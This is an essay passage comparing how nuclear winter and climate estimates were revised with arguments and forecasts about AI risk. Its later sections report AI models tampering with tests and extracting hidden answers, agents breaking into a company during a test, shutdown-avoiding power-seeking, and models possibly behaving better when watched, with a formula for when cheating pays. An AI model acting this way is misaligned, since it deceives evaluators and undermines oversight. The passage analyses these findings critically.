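The world was warming faster than many scientists had expected, even as critics argued that models warm too fast. The year 2023 was the hottest on record until 2024, which was about 1.5 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century. In March 2024 Schmidt wrote in *Nature* that 2023 had been about 0.2 °C warmer than forecasters expected and that the known causes did not fully explain it.

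Part of the heat came from El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific. Shiv Priyam Raghuraman and his colleagues searched climate simulations for temperature jumps as large as the one in 2023. Such jumps were rare overall, but they happened about one time in ten when an El Niño followed a long La Niña, its cool counterpart, as in 2023. On this evidence, the jump was unusual but within what existing models can produce.

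Helge Goessling and his colleagues found another contribution in satellite data, which showed that the Earth reflected unusually little sunlight in 2023, largely because it had fewer low clouds. They estimated that this could account for roughly the missing 0.2 °C. They could not determine how much of the cloud loss came from natural variation, a feedback from warming or the cleaner air that Hansen emphasises.

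Two hot years can't determine climate sensitivity. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C by 2025, which leaves less than 0.2 °C of 2024's warming for El Niño and other temporary influences. Changes in clouds over the next decade will be more informative. If cleaner air thinned the clouds, the loss should be greatest along shipping routes and downwind of East Asia, and should level off once pollution stops falling. If warming thinned them, the loss should continue as temperatures rise. Evidence that warming was the cause would weaken the case for discounting the hottest models, although their simulated ice ages would still be too cold.

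## What separates a legitimate revision from a rescue

Climate scientists gave less weight to their hottest models and kept the physics of greenhouse gases. When the Kuwaiti smoke stayed low, Turco kept the theory of nuclear winter and called the comparison irrelevant. In both cases scientists held on to a mechanism and set aside a result that did not fit. Six questions help to tell whether such a move is justified:

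1. Had the scientists said beforehand that the quantity was uncertain?
2. Did independent evidence force the change?
3. Have revisions gone both up and down?
4. Does the mechanism they kept have support that doesn't depend on the revised number?
5. Did the new version predict something that people later observed?
6. Did the conclusion shrink or grow with the estimate?

### What the questions can show

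The easiest condition to meet is warning in advance that an estimate is uncertain. Sagan and his co-authors deserve credit for calling their 1983 results "necessarily imprecise", but a warning that general can't be proved wrong. A stated range is more useful if it is narrow enough that later results could fall outside it. The top of the old range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, was three times the bottom. In the 1990 review, the top of the range for the optical depth of smoke was 43 times the bottom, so almost any later result would have fallen inside it.

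Schindler argues in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that a hypothesis is ad hoc if neither the theory it saves nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Newton's theory gave a reason to believe in Neptune, because it implies that a planet strays when something pulls on it. Schindler rejects the test philosophers often use, which counts a hypothesis as ad hoc if its only support is the problem it was meant to solve. Astronomers had no other evidence for Neptune until they saw it, yet he finds no sign that their colleagues thought the proposal ad hoc. Conversely, if a creationist claimed that God put fossils in the rocks to test people's faith, every newly discovered fossil would fit the claim without making it any less contrived.

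By this standard, nuclear winter researchers did not need new measurements to justify adding oceans to their models or raising the models' ceilings, because scientists already knew that oceans store heat and that the atmosphere continues above 32 kilometres. But further simulations that assume 5 Tg of soot do not support that figure, just as new fossils do not support the creationist's claim.

*Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* adds that a solution can be ad hoc because it doesn't diagnose the problem. The taller nuclear winter models pass this test, since the low ceiling in older models explains why their smoke came down too soon. Discounting the hottest climate models passes only in part. Those models' simulated ice ages showed that something was wrong, but researchers have only a plausible account of which cloud processes caused the error.

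The direction of past revisions can reveal a bias. If an estimate is unbiased, new evidence should raise it about as often as it lowers it, and five independent corrections would all go the same way only one time in sixteen. A long run in one direction suggests that the first figure was biased the other way, or that researchers looked for only one kind of error. All four explanations for the small effect of the Kuwaiti smoke lower the estimate, but this is weak evidence of bias because scientists were looking for reasons for a small effect.

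A new prediction does little to support a revision until someone tests it. Physicists in the late nineteenth century believed that light travels through an invisible ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald defended the ether theory by proposing that objects shrink as they move through the ether. As Schindler points out, their proposal made a further prediction, but a later experiment refuted that prediction.

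Facts that were already known can also count as evidence for a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos and his colleague Elie Zahar came to accept such facts as long as scientists had not devised the theory's core to explain them. Mercury's orbit could then count as evidence for Einstein's theory. By the same rule, the low ozone that Yu's group reproduced in the smoke of 2017 supports their model more than the height the smoke reached, which they had fitted. How much more a prediction should count than a known fact is disputed, and Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, notes historical evidence against giving predictions any extra weight.

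The last question is what people do with a revised number. Sagan (1983) called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and people kept making the argument after the predicted temperatures became much milder. Ross traces the idea of "self-assured destruction", in which even a successful first strike ruins the attacker's own climate, from Sagan's thinking in the 1980s to the research of the past two decades. It can be reasonable to keep a conclusion after an estimate is lowered, since a failed monsoon would be a disaster in a nuclear autumn too. But someone who keeps it should be able to name an amount of soot low enough that they would give it up.

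### The episodes compared

| Episode | Uncertainty stated first | Independent evidence | Revised both ways | Separate support for mechanism | Later observation | Conclusion moved too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear autumn, 1984–90 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Longer winters, from 2007 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Kuwait, 1991 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
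| Soot dispute, since 2018 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |
| Climate sensitivity, 1979–2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| High-sensitivity models, 2019–22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Partly |

These verdicts are judgements, and adding them up would be a mistake because some questions matter more than others. The mechanism has separate support in every episode, so that column cannot distinguish good revisions from bad ones. The columns for independent evidence and later observations distinguish the episodes much better, and climate sensitivity does well on both while the soot dispute does badly.

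The worst response by a scientist was to the Kuwait oil fires. Lakatos caricatures a bad repair as the claim that all bodies obey Newton "except for seventeen anomalous ones", which removes the problem without teaching anyone anything. Turco's reply, that the fires were too small to compare with a nuclear war, is better because it gives a reason for the lack of lofting. But it does not justify ignoring how little soot came from each kilogram of burning oil, which does not depend on the size of the smoke cloud.

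Robock's group had good reasons to extend the soot's lifetime, which made the predicted winters longer, and the famine estimates rightly grew as a result. But the meaning of "150 Tg" changed from mixed smoke to pure soot between 2007 and 2019, and a reader who saw the same tonnage in both papers could easily miss the change. The six questions don't help if nobody notices the revision.

Three answers of "not yet" in the soot dispute do not show that 5 Tg is wrong. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected to Lakatos that if scientists must abandon a programme that is doing badly, they will lose some that would have recovered, and if they may continue, the verdict seems pointless. Lakatos answered that he was appraising research, not giving advice, and that scientists could persist as long as they admitted their failures. By that standard, researchers can go on working with 5 Tg if they say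 each time that nobody has shown a war would produce it.

### A mechanism without a magnitude

A critic can accept everything in the column about mechanisms and still see no danger. Suppose that soot absorbs sunlight and lifts itself exactly as the models say, and that 100 small bombs explode over Indian and Pakistani cities. With the fuel that the Kanpur surveys suggest, Toon's formula gives about 1.2 Tg of soot. If only half of the bombs start mass fires, the total falls to 0.6 Tg. If rain removes half of the soot on the way up instead of a fifth, less than 0.4 Tg is left. Scaling down from Robock's simulation gives

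cooling = 1.25 °C × 0.375 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.1 °C

which is less than a tenth of the warming that people have already caused. The critic has not denied any mechanism, and every assumption is within the range that researchers still debate.

This objection is correct. Observations of self-lofting in wildfire smoke are not evidence that a particular war would cause famine, and a defender who cites them as such is changing the subject.

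One reply is that a risk can be serious even when the most likely outcome is mild. Xia and colleagues estimated that 5 Tg of soot would leave about 255 million people without food. If a nuclear war had a 10% chance of producing that much soot, the expected number would be about 25 million, not counting the effects of smaller amounts. The arithmetic is sound, but the 10% is invented. The reply depends on a derived probability, and no study has produced one.

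Knowing the mechanism tells people what to measure and gives governments a reason to pay for the measurement. Before 1982 nobody had a reason to estimate how much furniture there is in Karachi, but that quantity could now determine whether the effect is negligible or global. Scouras and colleagues recommend a sustained research programme to make such measurements, and they want governments to consider nuclear winter again when they make policy. The National Academies see a paradox: policy is needed most where uncertainty is largest. A government can reasonably take cheap precautions, such as storing food, based on a mechanism and a wide range of estimates, but it can't use them to derive a safe number of warheads.

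### Measuring the forcing

Climate scientists can answer the same critic because they have measured the cause. Carbon dioxide is 53% above its pre-industrial level, which is about 0.6 of a doubling. At 1.2 °C per doubling, that gives roughly 0.7 °C of eventual warming before counting feedbacks or other greenhouse gases. There is strong evidence that clouds and water vapour together add to this figure. Nuclear winter has no comparable starting figure, because the amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere could be close to zero.

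The two fields differ most in how precisely they know the forcing. The IPCC's uncertainty about the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide is about 12% either way. For a nuclear war, later work on fuel and rain has given little reason to narrow the 43-fold range of optical depths. Climate scientists also measure the forcing as it grows, so they can discover errors while the process is under way, as they did with the emissions in Hansen's scenarios.

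Aerosols are the exception in climate science. Estimates of their cooling effect differ by a factor of about four, and the dispute between Hansen and the IPCC has lasted longest here. Climate science has some of the same trouble as nuclear winter research when scientists lack good measurements of a forcing.

No one can observe the forcing from a nuclear war in advance. But the largest gap is partly due to neglect, because researchers can measure the fuel in cities in peacetime as easily as they measure carbon dioxide.

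### A core chosen in retrospect

If scientists wait to see which parts of a theory survive and then call those parts the core, the theory will look robust because no revision can damage its core. The history of nuclear winter gives some reason to suspect this. In the TTAPS model, sunlight could not lift the smoke and dust caused most of the late cold, whereas today's forecasts have a long winter caused by soot that rises as sunlight heats it. Researchers have also abandoned the 100 Tg threshold and removed nearly all of the forest smoke from their estimates.

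The way to check is to look at dates, since a mechanism can fairly claim credit for tests that came after someone had proposed it:

| Claim | First proposed | First calculated | Later test outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke from a war darkens and cools the land | 1982 | 1983 | Forest fires in 1987, Kuwait in 1991 |
| Sunlight lifts the smoke | 1982, as speculation | 1985 | Low smoke in Kuwait, rising smoke in 2017 |
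| Soot from burning cities stays up for several years | 2007 | 2007 | None |

The objection holds against anyone who counts self-lofting as a success for the TTAPS calculation, but not against the Los Alamos group, who published their simulations 32 years before the smoke rose over British Columbia. Turco and colleagues argued in 1983 that the smoke would stabilise. They deserve some credit for this, but less than they would for a calculation, because their argument did not include an estimate of how much smoke would survive.

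Scientists often publish a first version that they know is false. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, circling a fixed sun, although his third law requires the sun to move too. Lakatos calls such a starting point a "model" and says scientists know more or less how they will replace it. The missing oceans in TTAPS fit this description, because the paper estimated how much an ocean would reduce the cooling. The fixed smoke heights fit it less well, because TTAPS made no similar calculation for lofting.

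A revision can be legitimate even when it changes the meaning of the core claim. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. His followers blamed the many exceptions on impure samples, but careful purification did not remove them. In the early twentieth century, physicists found that one element can contain atoms of different weights that no chemical method can separate. The rule survived, approximately, because they changed what "pure element" meant. Lakatos calls this a creative step. It was legitimate because physicists could separate the different atoms by other means and weigh them.

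Self-lofting has also gained enough support since 1985 to count as core physics. The claim that soot from burning cities would stay in the atmosphere for several years is still an estimate. It follows from undisputed mechanisms, but the longest-lasting smoke used to test it came from forest fires and contained very little soot.

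## AI risk claims that resemble mechanisms

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence also argue in a chain of steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a well-known version by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that companies will be able to build AI systems that plan and act powerfully, and will have strong reasons to do so. He claims that giving these systems the goals people intend will be much harder than making them look good enough to use. He predicts that some of the systems with unintended goals will seek power over people, and eventually over all of humanity, which would be a catastrophe.

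Two general claims support the middle of this chain and are the best candidates for core mechanisms. One is that a system trained to maximise a measurable target will exploit gaps between the target and what people wanted. The other is that a system with almost any goal has reasons to gain resources and stay switched on.

### Training on a proxy

People can seldom measure exactly what they want from an AI system, so developers train it on a measurable proxy. In reinforcement learning, the system tries many actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces the resulting problem to Goodhart's law, the rule that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable when someone optimises hard for it. Thorstad gives an example of this problem, called reward hacking, from a simple simulation. Researchers rewarded an agent for reducing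 the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.

A small calculation shows when it pays. Suppose a coding system earns one point if its program passes a set of tests, and that it can pass honestly with probability h. It can also tamper with the tests, which works with probability c, but examiners catch it with probability d and then award nothing. A system that maximises its points will cheat if

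c × (1 − d) > h

If tampering works 95% of the time and examiners catch 10% of cases, cheating earns 0.86 points on average. A system that can honestly solve 60% of the problems earns more by cheating, while one that can solve 90% earns more by working honestly. More capable systems could therefore cheat more or less than weaker ones, depending on whether their honest work or their tampering improves faster.

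On an impossible task h is zero, so cheating raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of success. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) studies this case using coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated 54.0% of the time on one set based on real software repairs, although the researchers had worded the instructions to discourage it. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The 54% does not measure how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, because the researchers had removed every honest way to pass. It also suggests that GPT-5 was not simply maximising its score, unless it failed to find a way to cheat in the other cases.

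Another experiment looked at the effect of reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives language models multi-step tasks in which they can run code and change files, and compares DeepSeek-V3 with a close relative trained differently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero on a benchmark of this kind. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from the same base model by reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek-V3 had also learned from worked examples, which R1-Zero had not, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. The survey calls the evidence suggestive and does not conclude that larger models cheat more in general.

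*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested the gap between proxy and intention more directly. It adapted small grid-like worlds, first built for simpler agents, for language models. Each world has a reward that the model can observe and a hidden measure of safety. Leading models earned high rewards but did worse on the hidden measure, even without training on the task. Training them on the reward reliably raised their reward scores but did not improve their safety scores, and sometimes lowered them. This was a fair test because the two scores could have risen together. However, some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding the task, which makes the safety scores harder to interpret.

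In August 2026 OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, both reported this kind of behaviour in an incident that July. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

Proxy exploitation can reasonably be called a core mechanism, because researchers have produced it in very different systems and a sceptic who expects no catastrophe can repeat the experiments. It is less regular than the absorption of light by soot, since the rate of cheating depends on the model, the task and the chance of getting caught. There is also a large gap between a model that fakes a test result and one that overpowers humanity, and only a little evidence about behaviour within that gap. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites a 2025 study in which training models on harmless cheating led them to cheat in new ways, and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated situations.

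### Gaining resources and staying switched on

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

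In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at a conference in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem. They describe the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and study an agent that always chooses optimally for its rewards. They then ask what such an agent would do if the rewards were shuffled among the states.

Suppose the agent can end up in any of ten states and stay there for ever, and that one of them is being off. The ten states have ten different rewards. Across all the possible shuffles, each state gets the highest reward equally often, so

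share of shuffles that favour shutdown = 1 ÷ 10

An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown in the other 90%. The result comes from counting and does not assume that the agent fears death.

Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible rewards. States with more options usually have more power. For example, if every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two random numbers.

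The theorem is as certain as any other piece of mathematics, but its assumptions are far from real AI systems:

| Assumption | Real systems |
|---|---|
| The agent always chooses optimally | Trained systems seldom do in complicated settings |
| It knows which state it is in | Most real tasks hide part of the situation |
| One set of options contains a copy of another | Irregular chance events can spoil the match |
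| Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally | Designers try to choose good rewards |

Turner and colleagues acknowledge all four limits. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents choose optimally. It covers many decision-making procedures that someone can redirect by changing a setting, such as the goal. Turner later wrote on his website, turntrout, that the focus on optimal behaviour was misleading and that the follow-up had a better chance of applying to realistic agents.

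Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 lasting states and the outside world has nine, the same counting implies that an agent would enter Dreamland in 99% of the shuffles. Either engineers can make AI safe with a trick like this, or an intelligent agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is weak evidence of what the agent will do.

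He also argues that training does not select goals at random. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If the values he places on these four outcomes were shuffled at random, he would usually prefer one of the crimes, but his actual preference for helping isn't just luck. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't show that training produces the intended goals, though, and the experiments on reward hacking show that training can miss them. The goals training produces lie somewhere between the intended ones and random ones, and we can't use the theorem to work out where.

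This problem is much like the problem of the source term in nuclear winter, though Thorstad does not make the comparison. Climate models calculate the effects of soot that is assumed to be high in the atmosphere already, and the theorem calculates what follows from an assumed distribution of an agent's goals.

Even an agent that wants power may not want very much of it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* examines the instrumental convergence thesis with decision theory, including the case of an agent with randomly selected desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow's later work found a tendency to preserve options, but that disempowering people might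 reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He proves that power is useful for most goals under several definitions, for agents that maximise their expected success. He also proves that we often can't rank an agent's choices by how much power they give unless we know its goals. For example, a laboratory and a television station help with different goals, so neither need give more power overall. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since that would help with almost anything. Tarsney's result therefore applies best to the most dangerous systems, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

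Researchers could test the claim on weaker systems by training many copies of a model on different goals, offering each one computing power or passwords that its task doesn't require, and counting how many take them. If very few did, the thesis would be a poor guide to systems of that kind, whatever the theorem implies about ideal agents.

### Knowing what people value

*but exactly how complex and fragile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what it calls the traditional argument that AI is hard to align, or give the right goals. According to this argument, it is difficult to write down what kind of future people want, and most futures that fit a slightly wrong description would be worthless. Many people took this to mean that machines would struggle to understand human values, but language models later began to answer ethical questions sensibly.

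Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this success should have made some prominent pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more hopeful: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. He criticizes their claim that it would be hard to specify human values in a form that people could inspect and use. He does not accuse them of expecting advanced AI to misunderstand people. In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which follows an order to fill a cauldron and floods the room. GPT-4, by contrast, usually does what people mean, and anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get roughly the answer an ordinary person would give.

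The reply is that the argument was about what a system pursues, since a system can know that people would hate an outcome and still bring it about. Soares recalls that earlier writers argued an AI could learn about human values from Wikipedia, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

The distinction between understanding the intended goals and pursuing them predates GPT-4, so it was not invented afterward to rescue the argument. A 2017 MIRI research agenda, which Barnett quotes, states that building a system able to work out the intended goals is not enough, because developers must also make it pursue them. For example, people know why evolution made sex pleasant, yet they use contraception without regret.

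The same agenda also supports Barnett. It calls writing out human intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible", and suggests that systems might learn values from data, as they learn to recognise cats. So MIRI's researchers had given two reasons for pessimism, that values are hard to specify and that it is hard to make a system pursue them. Language models have weakened the first reason but not the second. If a conclusion should weaken when its support does, the pessimists should have become somewhat less worried, unless they had given the first reason very little weight.

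Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people in general science. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that a model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it. The models in *ImpossibleBench* often cheated despite instructions meant to prevent it, and models of that ability can easily explain why cheating is wrong. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model will act when it can earn a reward.

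But cheating on a test does not show indifference to human welfare either. In a later comment, Barnett restated his point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually do what users intend, without the extreme literalism of the old thought experiments. If the reply to every example is that the model "knows but doesn't care", that reply cannot be tested. A better defence would predict a difference in behaviour, for instance that models which act well under supervision will act worse when their input suggests that nobody is checking.

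### Differences from physical science

Climate scientists can use the conservation of energy to estimate, in a few lines, that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.2 °C of warming without feedbacks. No comparable law limits how often an AI system exploits its reward or how much power it seeks. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb without numbers, and Turner's theorem counts possible rewards without measuring any real system, so even together they don't give researchers a similar starting estimate.

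AI researchers also have no accepted hierarchy of models from simple to complex. A model of a single column of air can help explain a full climate simulation because both are based on the same equations. Nobody has shown that reward hacking has the same cause in a grid-world agent and a large language model. But because these systems differ so much, finding reward hacking in both is better evidence that it is a general problem than finding it in two similar language models.

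Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) has compared the evidence for AI risk and climate risk. Climate risk researchers have models with some proven validity and records of past temperature changes. Researchers studying misaligned AI rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments, present systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and a single precedent, the evolution of human intelligence. Garfinkel suggests that people may worry more about AI partly because its risks are hard to analyse, since a clearer view would probably reassure them. He doesn't think this makes the worry irrational, because a clearer view might also show that the danger is greater. His argument also fits nuclear winter, though he doesn't apply it there, because a survey of fuel in South Asian cities could greatly reduce or increase the concern.

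Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compared AI with nuclear winter in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They think comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking, and that the uncertain, spreading disruption of a nuclear winter is a better model. Their comparison is about the kind of harm AI might do, so it doesn't support the idea that AI risk has a core as well tested as the physics of soot.

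The largest difference is that designers keep changing AI systems. Soot absorbs light today just as it did in 1983, but a result from GPT-5 may not hold for its successor. Evidence about AI therefore goes out of date quickly, but engineers might also remove the problem, whereas nobody can stop soot from absorbing light.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, build on this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations adopt technology slowly and will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that followed orders as literally as Mickey's broom would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a power grid. This is a strong answer to concerns about accidents that show up early and do limited damage, but a weaker one to concerns about a system that behaves well in tests because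 it can recognise them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing each part, and so cannot tell what goals the systems have acquired. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure of a system able to overpower humanity could leave nobody to learn from it. If such a system existed and had the wrong goals, this would be a good reason not to rely on trial and error. But the argument takes for granted that the goals would be wrong enough, and the system powerful enough, to cause disaster.

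The two sides disagree about whether fixes made on weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and researchers can partly test that now. They could train a model until it stops cheating on known tasks, apply the same training to a more capable model, and then test both on new tasks whose loopholes neither has seen. It would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view if the stronger model cheated no more than the weaker one, and it would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view if cheating returned as capability grew. The newer Claude models' lower cheating rates are mildly encouraging, but they were measured on tasks with known loopholes, and *ImpossibleBench* found less improvement among OpenAI's models.

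## AI risk estimates that have been revised

The claims that AI systems tend to hack rewards and seek power do not imply a date or a probability. Forecasters estimate those from tests of current systems and their own judgement, and they often revise their estimates. Some revisions correct an amount, as when nuclear winter researchers found less timber in buildings than they had assumed. Others change what a number refers to, as when "150 Tg" first meant mixed smoke and later meant pure soot.

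### Time horizons

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, h the model's horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

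chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a mistake in this procedure. A penalty on large values of β had made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of the strongest models. METR removed the penalty on 3 March, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress.

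This closely resembles a corrected soot inventory, because the error was in the arithmetic, the definition stayed the same, and METR applied the fix to every model. The researcher who described the error then looked for other weaknesses, mostly using the results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Counting all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowered the horizon to 9 hours, even though it improved the model's record, because the curve could then fall more steeply.

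The human times are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. The longest times are probably too long, and correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. Most of the alternative analyses METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons, which suggests the published figures are somewhat high, but the results stayed within the stated margin of error, often a factor of two either way. METR (2026) had already warned in January that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

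A larger problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, the standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
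| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. The three figures come from applying different definitions of success to the same results, so the difference is more like the two meanings of "150 Tg" than a corrected count. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, and no scoring rule can recover that information. METR deserves credit for keeping its standard rule while publishing the alternatives, and it does not consider any of the three figures robust.

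It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals, based on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. This is a reasonable guess about one model, but someone who uses the trend to judge the model can't also count that model as evidence for the trend.

METR also found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. If future models behaved much better, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to hide bad behaviour. That could make the worry impossible to refute, since both good and bad behaviour would count as evidence for it. METR answers that outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell a well-behaved model from one that evades monitoring.

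### Forecasts of an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses METR's horizons to predict when AI will take over programming. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The group's forecasts centre on an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

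In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier forecasts for the arrival of an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he gives a 50% chance of one, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete, known as its time horizon, to double. Their earlier estimate was 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one.

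A rough calculation separates the two changes. Suppose the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three years then takes 12 doublings, and reaching one year takes 10.4:

old forecast = 12 × 5.5 = 66 months

with faster doubling = 12 × 4 = 48 months

with the lower requirement as well = 10.4 × 4 ≈ 42 months

Faster doubling moves the forecast 18 months earlier and the lower requirement moves it another 6, so the requirement accounts for about a quarter of the change. Its share is probably smaller in Kokotajlo's own model, where the last doublings go faster. Lifland moved his forecast by about as much without lowering his requirement, which also suggests that the doubling time accounts for most of the change.

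The shorter doubling time is mostly comparable to a corrected fuel inventory in nuclear winter research, because it came from new models, an improved set of tasks, and a new analysis of older results. The lower requirement has weaker support. Kokotajlo kept the definition of an automated coder but lowered his guess of the score it would need because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A fire researcher would be making a similar revision by doubling the estimate of soot per tonne of fuel after watching an impressive fire, without measuring the soot.

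The forecasts have not always moved earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, list both men's medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last column applies the shift of about 1.5 years that they reported in April:

| | 2021 | End of 2022 | April 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
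|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2029 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | End of 2030 | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland | 2060 | 2050 | 2031 | 2035 | Start of 2035 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, a long enough run to suggest bias. He attributes some of the moves to test results, but thinks one came partly from spending time around people who expected AGI soon. In July 2025 he moved it later by two years, partly because the group had corrected its model. The blogger titotal had criticised that model in detail, and Lifland accepted some of the criticism.

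### New methods and a new condition

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming at AI companies. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder needs an uplift of 20. That gives

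time left = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or about May 2028. But today's uplift is uncertain. An internal survey at Anthropic gave 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study gave 1.04 to 1.2, and METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With 1.04, the date is spring 2030.

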